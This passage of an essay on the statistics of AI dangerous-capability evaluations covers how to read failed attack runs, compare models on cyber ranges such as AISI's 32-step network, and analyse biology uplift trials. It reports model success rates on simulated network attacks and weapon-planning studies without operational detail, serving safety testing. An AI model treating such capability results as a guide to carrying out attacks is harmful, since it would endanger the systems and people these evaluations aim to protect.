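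Mythos Preview shows how quickly evidence of failure can become outdated. In April 2026, outside testers found that an early version couldn't complete a simulated industrial network within its token limit. Anthropic called the outside results lower bounds because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit. A newer version then completed Cooling Tower, an industrial network that no model had solved before. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens and that performance was still rising at that limit too. Repeating the April test with the same version and token limit might have produced a long run of failures and a very low upper bound on the success rate, but that bound would have been a poor guide to how the newer version performed.

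Attackers can also make more attempts than the evaluator did. After n failures on a target, a success rate at the upper limit would give an attacker with n attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. So 250 failures can't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes 250 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of breaking a particular target is below 10%, an evaluator needs about 29 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. For an attacker with ten attempts, that means about 285.

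### Thresholds that require ruling a capability out

The asymmetry matters for safety frameworks because their thresholds can be easy to confirm but very hard to rule out. OpenAI counts a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

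A single network can't show that a model meets the condition about many systems, however often the model solves it. But one verified attack is strong evidence that the model meets the condition about a new attack. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. The setup error weakens this evidence somewhat, because the models began with internal access and so didn't have to carry out the whole attack.

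To show that a model falls below the threshold, a developer would have to rule out both conditions for every relevant system. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which describes such evidence more accurately than "the model is below the threshold". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how a developer could have made the opposite mistake. On FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, the model left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved no Elite ones, but it solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs.

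No finite number of failures rules out a capability completely, so a rule that required this would treat every model as dangerous. Developers can instead decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For example, a developer might require 95% confidence that a model can exploit fewer than 10% of a defined population of flaws, with a stated budget per flaw. The model would meet this standard if it failed on all of 29 randomly drawn flaws, or on all but one of 46. The one success would still prove that the model can exploit that flaw, and the developer would have to decide whether that alone was unacceptable.

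Failures on easier tasks can rule out more capabilities. If a model can't find a planted weakness in an undefended network, it is unlikely to find its own way into a defended one. This argument depends on knowing which task is easier for the model, and expert judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to that, as the GPQA-Diamond results showed.

Evaluators should also look at how far each failed run got. A model that reaches step 30 of a 32-step attack in every run and one that never gets past step 2 both have a success rate of 0% and, for the same number of runs, the same upper limit on the true rate. The first may need only a slightly larger budget or a better prompt. If a model is still making progress when the budget runs out, the evaluator should raise the budget before running more trials, because the failures may reflect the budget rather than the model's ability.

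## How should models be compared, and trials divided among targets?

Suppose a second model attacks the same eight flaws as the model in the eight-target example, again with 25 trials on each, and succeeds in 72 of 200 trials, or 36%, compared with 30% for the first model. As estimates for flaws of this kind, both rates have standard errors of about 15 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of targets, which was the same for both models, so the 6-point gap could be more than noise even though it is much smaller than either standard error.

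### The difference on each target

In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each target, then averages the differences.

| Target | First model | Second model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | +4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | +16 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | +12 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | +8 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | +4 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | +4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
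| All | 60 | 72 | +6 |

The standard error now depends on the variation in the eight differences rather than in the success rates. The differences have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the standard error is 5.7/√8 = 2.0 points. With the t multiplier of 2.36, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points.

An evaluator who treated the two success rates as unrelated would get a standard error of √(15.1² + 14.7²), or about 21 points. The general formula for models A and B is:

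SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the two models' success rates across targets. In the example it is 0.99, because the same flaws are easy for both models. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore cancels, which is why Miller recommends pairing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares pairing to exams, where a 10-point gap between two candidates means more if both sat the same exam than if one sat last year's.

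The usual calculation, which treats all 400 trials as independent, overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two models, although it understates the uncertainty in a single rate. It gives the difference a standard error of 4.7 points, so by this calculation the second model's lead isn't significant (p = 0.20).

However, the standard error of 2.0 points is probably too low. Chance variation between trials on the same target would alone give the difference a standard error of about 2.6 points, and real variation between targets could only add to that. The eight differences must have fallen unusually close together by chance. For these eight flaws alone, a standard error of 2.6 points gives an interval of 0.9 to 11.1 points, which still favours the second model.

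### The sign-flip test and its floor

The t interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, while the sign-flip test assumes only that they are symmetric around zero if the models are equally good. As *Randomization Inference* explains, a difference of +16 would then have been just as likely to come out as −16. Like the wild cluster bootstrap, the test flips the signs of whole targets' differences. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

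The models do not differ on targets 1 and 8, so only six differences can be reversed, which gives 64 patterns. All six differences favour the second model, so only the original pattern and the one with all six reversed are this extreme, and p is 2/64, or 0.031. This result is fragile, because removing any one of those six targets would raise p to 0.0625.

The smallest possible two-sided p-value depends only on the number of targets:

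| Targets | Sign patterns | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.001 |

With five targets, p can't fall below 0.0625, even if one model succeeds in all 1,000 trials on every target and the other never succeeds. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* that the test therefore needs at least six clusters to be useful at the 5% level.

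Such a lopsided result is significant if the claim covers only those five targets. An evaluator can test that narrower claim by shuffling trials between the two models within each target, and the p-value can then fall below 0.0625. In the eight-target example, this gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The floor of 0.0625 matters when the five targets stand for others, because with no real difference between the models, all five would favor the same model one time in 16, just as five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16.

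The sign-flip test also requires a difference between the two models' results to be calculated within each cluster. If one model attacked targets 1 to 4 and the other attacked targets 5 to 8, this couldn't be done for any target. Cai and colleagues suggest using coarser clusters in such cases. The evaluator could pair each target from one half with a similar target from the other, but this would leave only four clusters, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.125.

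### Targets of a different kind

A precise paired result may not hold for other kinds of target. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with models that only their developers control. On 70 short hacking tasks, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On AISI's 32-step corporate network task, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, roughly level with the older Opus 4.5.

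More trials on the short tasks, or more tasks like them, would not have revealed this. Long attacks seem to require something that the short tasks hardly test. Similarly, the interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points applies to flaws like the eight in the example. If those were all flaws in web applications, the second model might have no lead, or a much larger one, on flaws in operating systems.

### More trials or more targets?

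The average success rate over k targets, with N trials divided equally among them, has the variance already used for the design effect:

variance of the mean = B/k + W/N

Extra trials reduce only the second term. In the eight-target example, the variance between targets, B, is 0.180 and the variance within them, W, is 0.0525, which gives:

| Design | Targets | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
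| Original | 8 | 200 | 15.1 points |
| Ten times the trials | 8 | 2,000 | 15.0 points |
| Twice the targets | 16 | 200 | 10.7 points |
| One trial per target | 200 | 200 | 3.4 points |

One trial per target is the most precise way to spend 200 trials, but only if new targets cost nothing. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of trials per target for a fixed budget:

m = √(W/B × cost of a target / cost of a trial)

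In the example, if adding a target takes as many resources as running 100 trials, the best number of trials per target is about 5. If it takes as many as 1,000 trials, the best number is about 17. Running 25 trials on each target makes sense only if adding a target takes as many resources as about 2,100 trials.

This formula applies to a model's average success rate on targets in general. More trials on the same targets help much more in estimating other quantities. For the average success rate on these eight flaws alone, ten times as many trials would lower the standard error from 1.6 to 0.5 points. Detecting rare successes also takes many trials. A model with a 4% success rate on a flaw would fail 25 attempts in a row 36% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 2% of the time. An evaluator who wants to estimate pass@100 directly needs at least 100 trials on each target.

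More trials can also make comparisons between models more precise. Wang compared pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, luck usually adds more noise than differences between questions do. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 points for significance without pairing or repeated answers, but by only 2 to 4 points with both. In the eight-target example, the differences between the models vary no more than they would by luck alone, so extra trials would probably sharpen the comparison but barely improve the estimate of either model's own rate.

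An evaluator interested only in the eight flaws could also divide the trials unequally, giving more to targets with success rates closer to 50%, where results vary most by chance. If the evaluator knew the rates in advance, the best division of 200 trials would lower the standard error from 1.6 to 1.2 points. But equal numbers are the safer default, because under that division targets that seemed impossible would get no trials, and the evaluator would never see a rare success there.

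### Two expensive networks

AISI's corporate network, The Last Ones, contains about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step chain of attacks. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. In spring 2026, AISI had only one other network of this kind, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site and has seven steps.

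Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why such networks are scarce. AISI runs them as virtual machines on its own servers so that they can include several operating systems and realistic firewalls. Software can generate networks automatically, but these tend to lack a coherent story in which, for example, a document in one part reveals the layout of another. Most of the people who could build better ones are busy defending real systems.

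A run is cheap compared with a network. AISI estimated that a run with 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If networks varied as much as the flaws in the eight-target example, ten runs per network would be optimal at $85 per run and about $29,000 per network. A realistic network probably costs more than that, so ten runs are not excessive.

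For its April comparison on The Last Ones, AISI ran different numbers of attempts with different models:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

Readers should compare models at the same budget and check how many runs remain at that budget. For some models, average progress could shift just after 10 million tokens, a point marked on AISI's chart, because most of the runs have ended. The chart's shaded bands show the range from the worst run to the best, and they are easy to misread because, unlike a confidence interval, this range tends to widen as the number of runs increases.

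Many short runs can't replace a few long ones. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Fifteen runs that each stopped before 10 million tokens would miss all of those successes.

Ten runs per model are too few to distinguish models with fairly similar success rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37. AISI would need about 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

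Even 4,000 runs per model would show only which model is better at The Last Ones. With two networks as the units, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.5. AISI left the networks out of its estimates of how long a task models can complete because it had only two. It also called its comparison of downloadable and closed models on the networks weaker evidence than its results on the 70 short tasks. Shared collections such as *AgentCyberRange*, which includes several openly available networks, could give evaluators more targets without each having to build their own.

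### Do the steps count as data?

Ten runs of a 32-step task give ten measurements, each the number of steps a run completed, rather than 320. The steps form a chain, so a run that stalls at step 11 also misses the 21 steps after it. Mythos Preview's first version completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%. The usual formula would give this a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but it would wrongly treat the 320 steps as independent.

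The published figures imply a standard error of at least 2.2 steps, or 6.8 points. Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The standard error would be 2.2 steps if those seven had all stopped at the same point, and any variation among them would make it larger.

Step counts are still useful because they distinguish a run that nearly succeeded from one that barely started. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, tested a Chinese model on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best closed models in 6 and 7. Comparing Kimi K3 with each of them on completions alone, Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.057 and 0.020. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A test on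 the ten step counts for each model would probably separate them more clearly, but it requires the result of every run.

The steps aren't equally hard, so a model that averages 17 steps isn't necessarily halfway to a full attack. One difficult step may stop nearly every run. AISI points out that progress charts alone can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It helps to report how many runs reached each step and how many got past it.

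### Comparing many models

The more models an evaluator tests, the larger the gap between the best and the worst will be by chance. Suppose five equally capable models each make ten attempts at a network, with a 40% chance of completing it on each attempt. The best will complete it about 5.8 times on average and the worst about 2.3. An evaluator who picked out those two and tested the difference as if they were the only models tested would too often find a difference that isn't there.

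Holm's method corrects for making multiple comparisons. The evaluator sorts all the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. Differences count as significant, in that order, until the first product above 0.05.

Chandrahas applied the method to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only overall scores were available, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers to each question. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

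With few targets, the sign-flip test cannot give p-values small enough to remain significant after correction for many comparisons. On eight targets the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so no difference can remain significant if there are more than six comparisons, which is the number of pairs among four models. Comparing every pair among nine models would require at least 11 targets for any difference to remain significant. The p-value of 0.031 in the eight-target example would lose significance if even one more comparison were added with an equal or larger p-value.

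Correcting for every comparison also makes a real rise in a dangerous capability easier to miss. The evaluator can reduce this risk by naming one main comparison before the test, such as the new model against its predecessor, and correcting only the others. The report should still state how many comparisons the evaluator made, because readers need that number to judge whether a difference that stands out could be due to chance.

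### Stopping early

Checking the results repeatedly, like comparing many models, raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If an evaluator tests for a difference after each fifth of the planned trials and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, two equally capable models will appear to differ about 14% of the time instead of 5%. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues recommend evaluating language models with sequential tests, which can account for repeated checks from the start.

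Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate. If a model exploits a flaw in 4% of attempts, dividing the one success by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 13% on average. This bias doesn't matter if the only question is whether the model can exploit the flaw at all.

Stopping after a run of failures carries the opposite risk. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the manual for its testing software, suggests that evaluators can skip the remaining repeats of a question after several consistent answers. On a flaw with a 4% success rate, the model would fail its first five attempts 82% of the time, and an evaluator who stopped there would record the flaw as unsolved. The average success rate over all targets would hardly change, but pass@k and the share of targets solved at least once could be much too low.

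AISI has also released optstop, a program for deciding when to stop running trials. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two main rules, which are to stop when the credible interval is narrow enough or when further trials barely narrow it. In nine tests of up to 200 questions with ten repeats each, optstop would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, with little change in the scores.

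Pilditch argues that Bayesian results remain valid whatever the stopping rule, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. This holds if the model is right. In a simulation of the model that optstop uses for pass-or-fail scores, however, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data, and says that optstop guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true rate.

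Those savings came from benchmarks with about 200 questions. With eight targets as different as those in the example, the interval for flaws in general could never become as narrow as the 5 points that Pilditch required. Optstop would probably stop under its second rule, when extra trials no longer helped. That would be sensible for estimating the average, but might be too early to find rare successes on the hardest flaws.

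AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a single success may be what the test is meant to find. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This safeguard may not apply to a flaw that the model exploits 4% of the time, so an evaluator looking for rare successes should set a minimum number of trials for every target before starting.

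## What changes when the trials involve people, as in biology uplift studies?

An uplift study measures what people achieve with a model's help. The researcher randomly gives some participants access to a model, leaves the others (the control group) with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and scores everyone's work. This is a comparison, like the one between two models on the same eight flaws. But while an evaluator can reset a software target after each trial, someone who has worked through a task with a model can't attempt it again as if for the first time.

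A trial is now one attempt by a person or team at one task. Two trials may resemble each other because they share a person, a team, a grader, a laboratory or a task.

### What does random assignment remove?

Random assignment ensures that nothing about the participants systematically favours either group. Chance can still put more of the able people in one group, so the interval has to allow for differences between people. Whether it must also allow for differences between graders or laboratories depends on whether both groups use the same ones.

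Suppose one grader is ten points stricter than another. If each marks half of each group's work, the strictness lowers both averages equally and doesn't change the estimated uplift. If the strict grader marks everyone who had access to the model and the lenient one marks everyone else, the estimated uplift is ten points too low, and recruiting more participants won't correct the error.

| What trials share | What cancels out | What remains |
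|---|---|---|
| A person | General skill, if the person does some tasks with the model and some without | How much that person gains from the model |
| A team | Nothing, if the whole team has the model or the whole team lacks it | All differences between teams |
| A grader | Strictness, if the grader marks both groups equally | Any liking for the kind of work that model users produce |
| A laboratory | Equipment and staff, if both groups work there | All differences between laboratories, if each group has its own |
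| A task | Difficulty, if both groups do the task | How much the model helps on that task |

Not telling graders which participants had the model helps prevent them from favouring a group, but they may still be able to guess from the responses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants with models wrote about 38 more words per response and used more step-by-step lists.

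### Forty people in ten teams

Suppose a researcher divides 40 people into ten teams of four and gives five of the teams access to a model. Everyone hands in their own plan, but teammates share ideas, so their scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, and the effective sample size is 40/1.9, or about 21 people.

The standard error is √1.9, or 1.38, times what it would be for 40 unrelated people. The t multiplier also rises, from 2.02 to 2.31, because ten teams leave only 8 degrees of freedom. Together these make the interval 57% wider. If the model made no difference, a researcher who ignored the teams would still find a significant effect about one time in six, instead of one time in twenty. Having each team submit one joint plan would avoid this mistake, because there would be only ten scores to analyze.

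If each group of four is made up of people who work separately in the same laboratory, the researcher can give the model to two of them. What the four share then cancels out when the two pairs are compared. With the same correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimated uplift is 0.7 times what it would be for unrelated people, instead of 1.9 times, provided the model helps equally in every laboratory.

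Giving the model to only some members of a team would spoil the comparison, because they would pass its answers to their teammates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics and other fields, recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants can affect one another. If help spreads within teams, the researcher should randomize whole teams and use the number of teams, rather than the number of people, as the sample size.

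RAND's 2024 red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, is an early example. Small teams planned an imagined attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated the plans, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The unit of analysis was the team, and there were only about a dozen teams. Even with an ideal design, a study of 12 teams has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations of the teams' scores, so this study would probably have missed a moderate uplift. The models tested are also long out of date.

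Anthropic ran a team exercise with even fewer units before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Each of five teams paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in language models to plan how to protect a crop from an imagined engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a generalist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that in this scenario generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise.

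The same graders rated all five teams, so a strict grader couldn't bias the comparison. But even if expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to pick two teams out of five. With five teams, we can't distinguish a small gap from none, or rule out a large one. If we left out either specialist team, one person would represent all specialists.

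The exercise also did not measure uplift, because every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model, but their opinion can't replace a control group.

### Why can't more participants make up for a single task?

People and tasks are crossed when each person attempts several tasks and several people attempt each task, like the language models and economics problems in Akimitsu's study. A statistical model with crossed random effects treats both people and tasks as samples from larger populations, as social psychologists learned to do with participants and photographs. In a simple version, a person's score on a task is:

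score = average + skill + ease + access × (uplift + personal gain + task gain) + luck

Access is 1 for people with the AI model and 0 for the others. Skill and personal gain vary by person, and ease and task gain vary by task.

Suppose n people in each group all do the same k tasks. The ease of the tasks cancels out. Write P for the variance in skill, T for the variance in task gain and L for the variance due to luck. If everyone's personal gain is the same, the variance of the estimated uplift is:

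2P/n + T/k + 2L/(nk)

Recruiting more people reduces every term except T/k, which only more tasks can reduce. The table uses invented standard deviations of 15 points for skill, 20 for task gain and 25 for luck.

| People per group | Tasks | Standard error for these tasks only | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9.2 points | 22.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 20.0 points |
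| 20 | 5 | 5.9 points | 10.7 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5.1 points | 6.8 points |

With 2,000 people per group and one task, the standard error calculated from the data would be 0.9 points, although the average uplift on such tasks could easily be 20 points higher or lower than the estimate. Data from a single task contain only the sum of the average uplift and that task's own gain, so the researcher couldn't estimate T or detect the problem.

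Real tasks can differ even more than this. Zhang and colleagues gave several long problems to people who could program, with about 15 people per problem. On one coding problem, the average score was 17% without models and 78% with them. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. On a long virology problem, the control group did slightly better, with 58% against 53%. A study that used only one of these problems could have found a large uplift, no uplift or a small decline.

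The virology result is probably peculiar to this task. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, which left little for a model to find.

### Ten people and about 390 answers

The rest of Zhang and colleagues' study had the opposite structure, with many tasks and few people. Ten novices, mostly from fields such as English and film, answered questions from six sets of biology tests, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. The study planned to have two people answer most questions and one person answer each of the others, for a total of about 390 answers, or 39 per person.

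Alternating cancels out each person's general skill, but not differences in how much people gain from the models. For those differences, the sample size is ten people, however many questions they answer. One person with an unusual talent for using models would affect about a tenth of the answers. An evaluator can check for this by recomputing the result with each person left out in turn.

For features of the written responses, such as length, Zhang and colleagues fitted statistical models with random effects for both participants and questions. They also tried to let the effect of model access vary between participants, but dropped this when the calculation failed. This treats the effect as the same for everyone, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Accuracy has the same crossed structure, so an interval for the gain in accuracy should allow for the same kinds of variation.

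### Anthropic's trials with a single task

Few developers have published uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed one trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In a group of eight, one person who scores 40 points above the rest raises the average by five points.

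In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Leaving out the Mythos Preview group's best protocol, which had two failures, would raise its average only from 4.3 failures to 4.5, so the low average doesn't depend on one exceptional participant. The control group's average is more sensitive to individual results, because each person accounts for a sixth of it. The same six people are also the baseline for Opus 4.6, so if they happened to be weak,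 both models would look more helpful than they are.

The table does not establish that Opus 4.6 helped less than the older Opus 4.5. Random assignment makes groups comparable only within the same trial, and the Opus 4.5 group was in an earlier one. That group could also spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results.

All these groups worked on the same protocol, so the intervals can't cover any other.

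Anthropic also gave ten biologists the model for a broader planning task and had several outside experts grade each plan. It calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, so the graders had to judge the uplift themselves. Such judgments can vary a lot. When three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and Anthropic reports that the third gave it 0. The average is 2, but it would be 3 without the third expert and 1.5 without one of the other two.

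### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the research group Active Site that tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Of these people, 77 could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

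The analysis largely matched the design. A statistician randomized individuals, participants worked independently, and the main test counted each person once. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them and didn't know which were which, so any drift in the measurements affected both groups alike. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

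However, the two groups worked in separate spaces. If equipment had failed or supplies had gone bad in one space, only that group's results would have suffered, and the analysis couldn't have separated this from the effect of the models. Hurlbert's ecologists had the same problem when they fertilized one pond and left another alone. Separating the groups made sense, because a shared room would have let the control group see what the model users were doing. Using a second pair of rooms, or having the groups swap rooms halfway through, would have reduced the risk.

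The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, which 69% of people with models completed, compared with 55% of the control group (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The smaller p-value is less trustworthy than it seems, because dropping people after random assignment can create differences between the groups that aren't due to chance, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Holm's correction for four tasks would raise the 0.025 to 0.10.

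Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. If the steps were independent, a result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials. But they aren't independent, because the same people attempted all the steps, and the steps form chains like those in AISI's corporate network. The researchers avoided this problem by recording only the furthest step each person reached on each task. They estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

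After seeing the main results, they combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model with random effects for people and partial pooling across tasks. It predicted individual outcomes much better than a version that left out differences between people, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed on several tasks. The model estimated that access would multiply the success rate on a new task of this type by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the right quantity for generalizing, but with only five tasks, the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior.

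### Why are ratios unstable when successes are few?

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with a model by their performance without one. A ratio of 5 means the model multiplies performance by five. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so different studies are easier to compare.

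In the Active Site trial, the ratio of completion rates is 5.2%/6.6%, or 0.79. Write a and b for the numbers of successes in the two groups, and n and m for the numbers of people. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately:

SE = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, the risk ratio is 0.79 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.65. The 95% interval is found by dividing and multiplying 0.79 by 3.6, which gives 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend only on the number of successes. The interval would have been no narrower if the nine successes had come from 153,000 people instead of 153.

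A few participants can therefore reverse the result. If one more person with a model and one fewer person without one had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Leaving out two of the five people who succeeded in the control group would raise the observed ratio to 1.28.

The coding problem with average scores of 17% and 78% is probably an even more extreme case. If people could only pass or fail, those averages match one success among six people without models and seven among nine with them, a ratio of 4.7. One more success in the control group would lower the ratio to 2.3, and one fewer would make it infinite.

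Vaccaro and colleagues suggest treating an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. This is reasonable if the task is impossible without the model, but a small control group can't show that it is. If people succeed 5% of the time without the model, there is a 74% chance that all six people in a control group will fail. One success in the group with the model would then be enough to trigger the warning. After six failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 39%, so the evaluator can't rule out that a third of people would succeed without the model.

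Odds ratios can also mislead if readers take them for ratios of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times. The gap between the two ratios grows as success becomes more common. On one of their tests, average scores of 10% and 41% give a ratio of 4.0 but an odds ratio of 6.1.

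The safest report gives the number of successes and the number of people in each group, then the difference in percentage points and the ratio, each with an interval. In the Active Site trial, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval of −9.9 to 6.9.

### What can a null result rule out?

The Active Site trial ruled out a gain of 20 percentage points, but not a doubling of a very low success rate. "No significant difference" is a poor summary of the result because it leaves this out. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected models to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. That gain of 21.6 points is far outside the interval for the difference, but the equivalent ratio of 2.15 is inside the interval for the ratio.

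The trial had so little power because hardly anyone succeeded in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 435 people per group. Laboratory trials of that size would be very expensive, so easier tasks or measures of partial progress are more realistic.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead of simply claiming no difference. The researcher decides in advance how large an uplift would matter, then checks whether the data exclude it. The paper gives a ratio of at least 5 as an example of a worrying effect. The upper end of the Active Site interval is 2.62, so a developer who had set the limit at 5 beforehand could have ruled out an uplift that large for these tasks, people and models, but could not have ruled out a doubling.

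Those conditions matter a great deal. The models date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues used models of about the same age and found a large uplift on most of their tests, where people answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Both results can be true, because a model may help far more with written questions than with lab work.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for uplift should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, to reduce false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 but want a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter (95% power), because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants than the common standard of 80% power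 at 0.05, the higher power requires about two thirds more, and meeting both would require two and a half times as many.

The stricter threshold is suitable for claiming that a model gives people a new ability. It is a bad rule for deciding that a model is safe, because a trial with six people in the control group will usually fail to meet it even when the uplift is large.

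## What do reporting standards require, and what do published reports disclose?

Under the most thorough reporting standard for dangerous capability evaluations, researchers should report the number of test items and a measure of uncertainty, but they can meet the standard without stating which trials they treated as independent.

### STREAM

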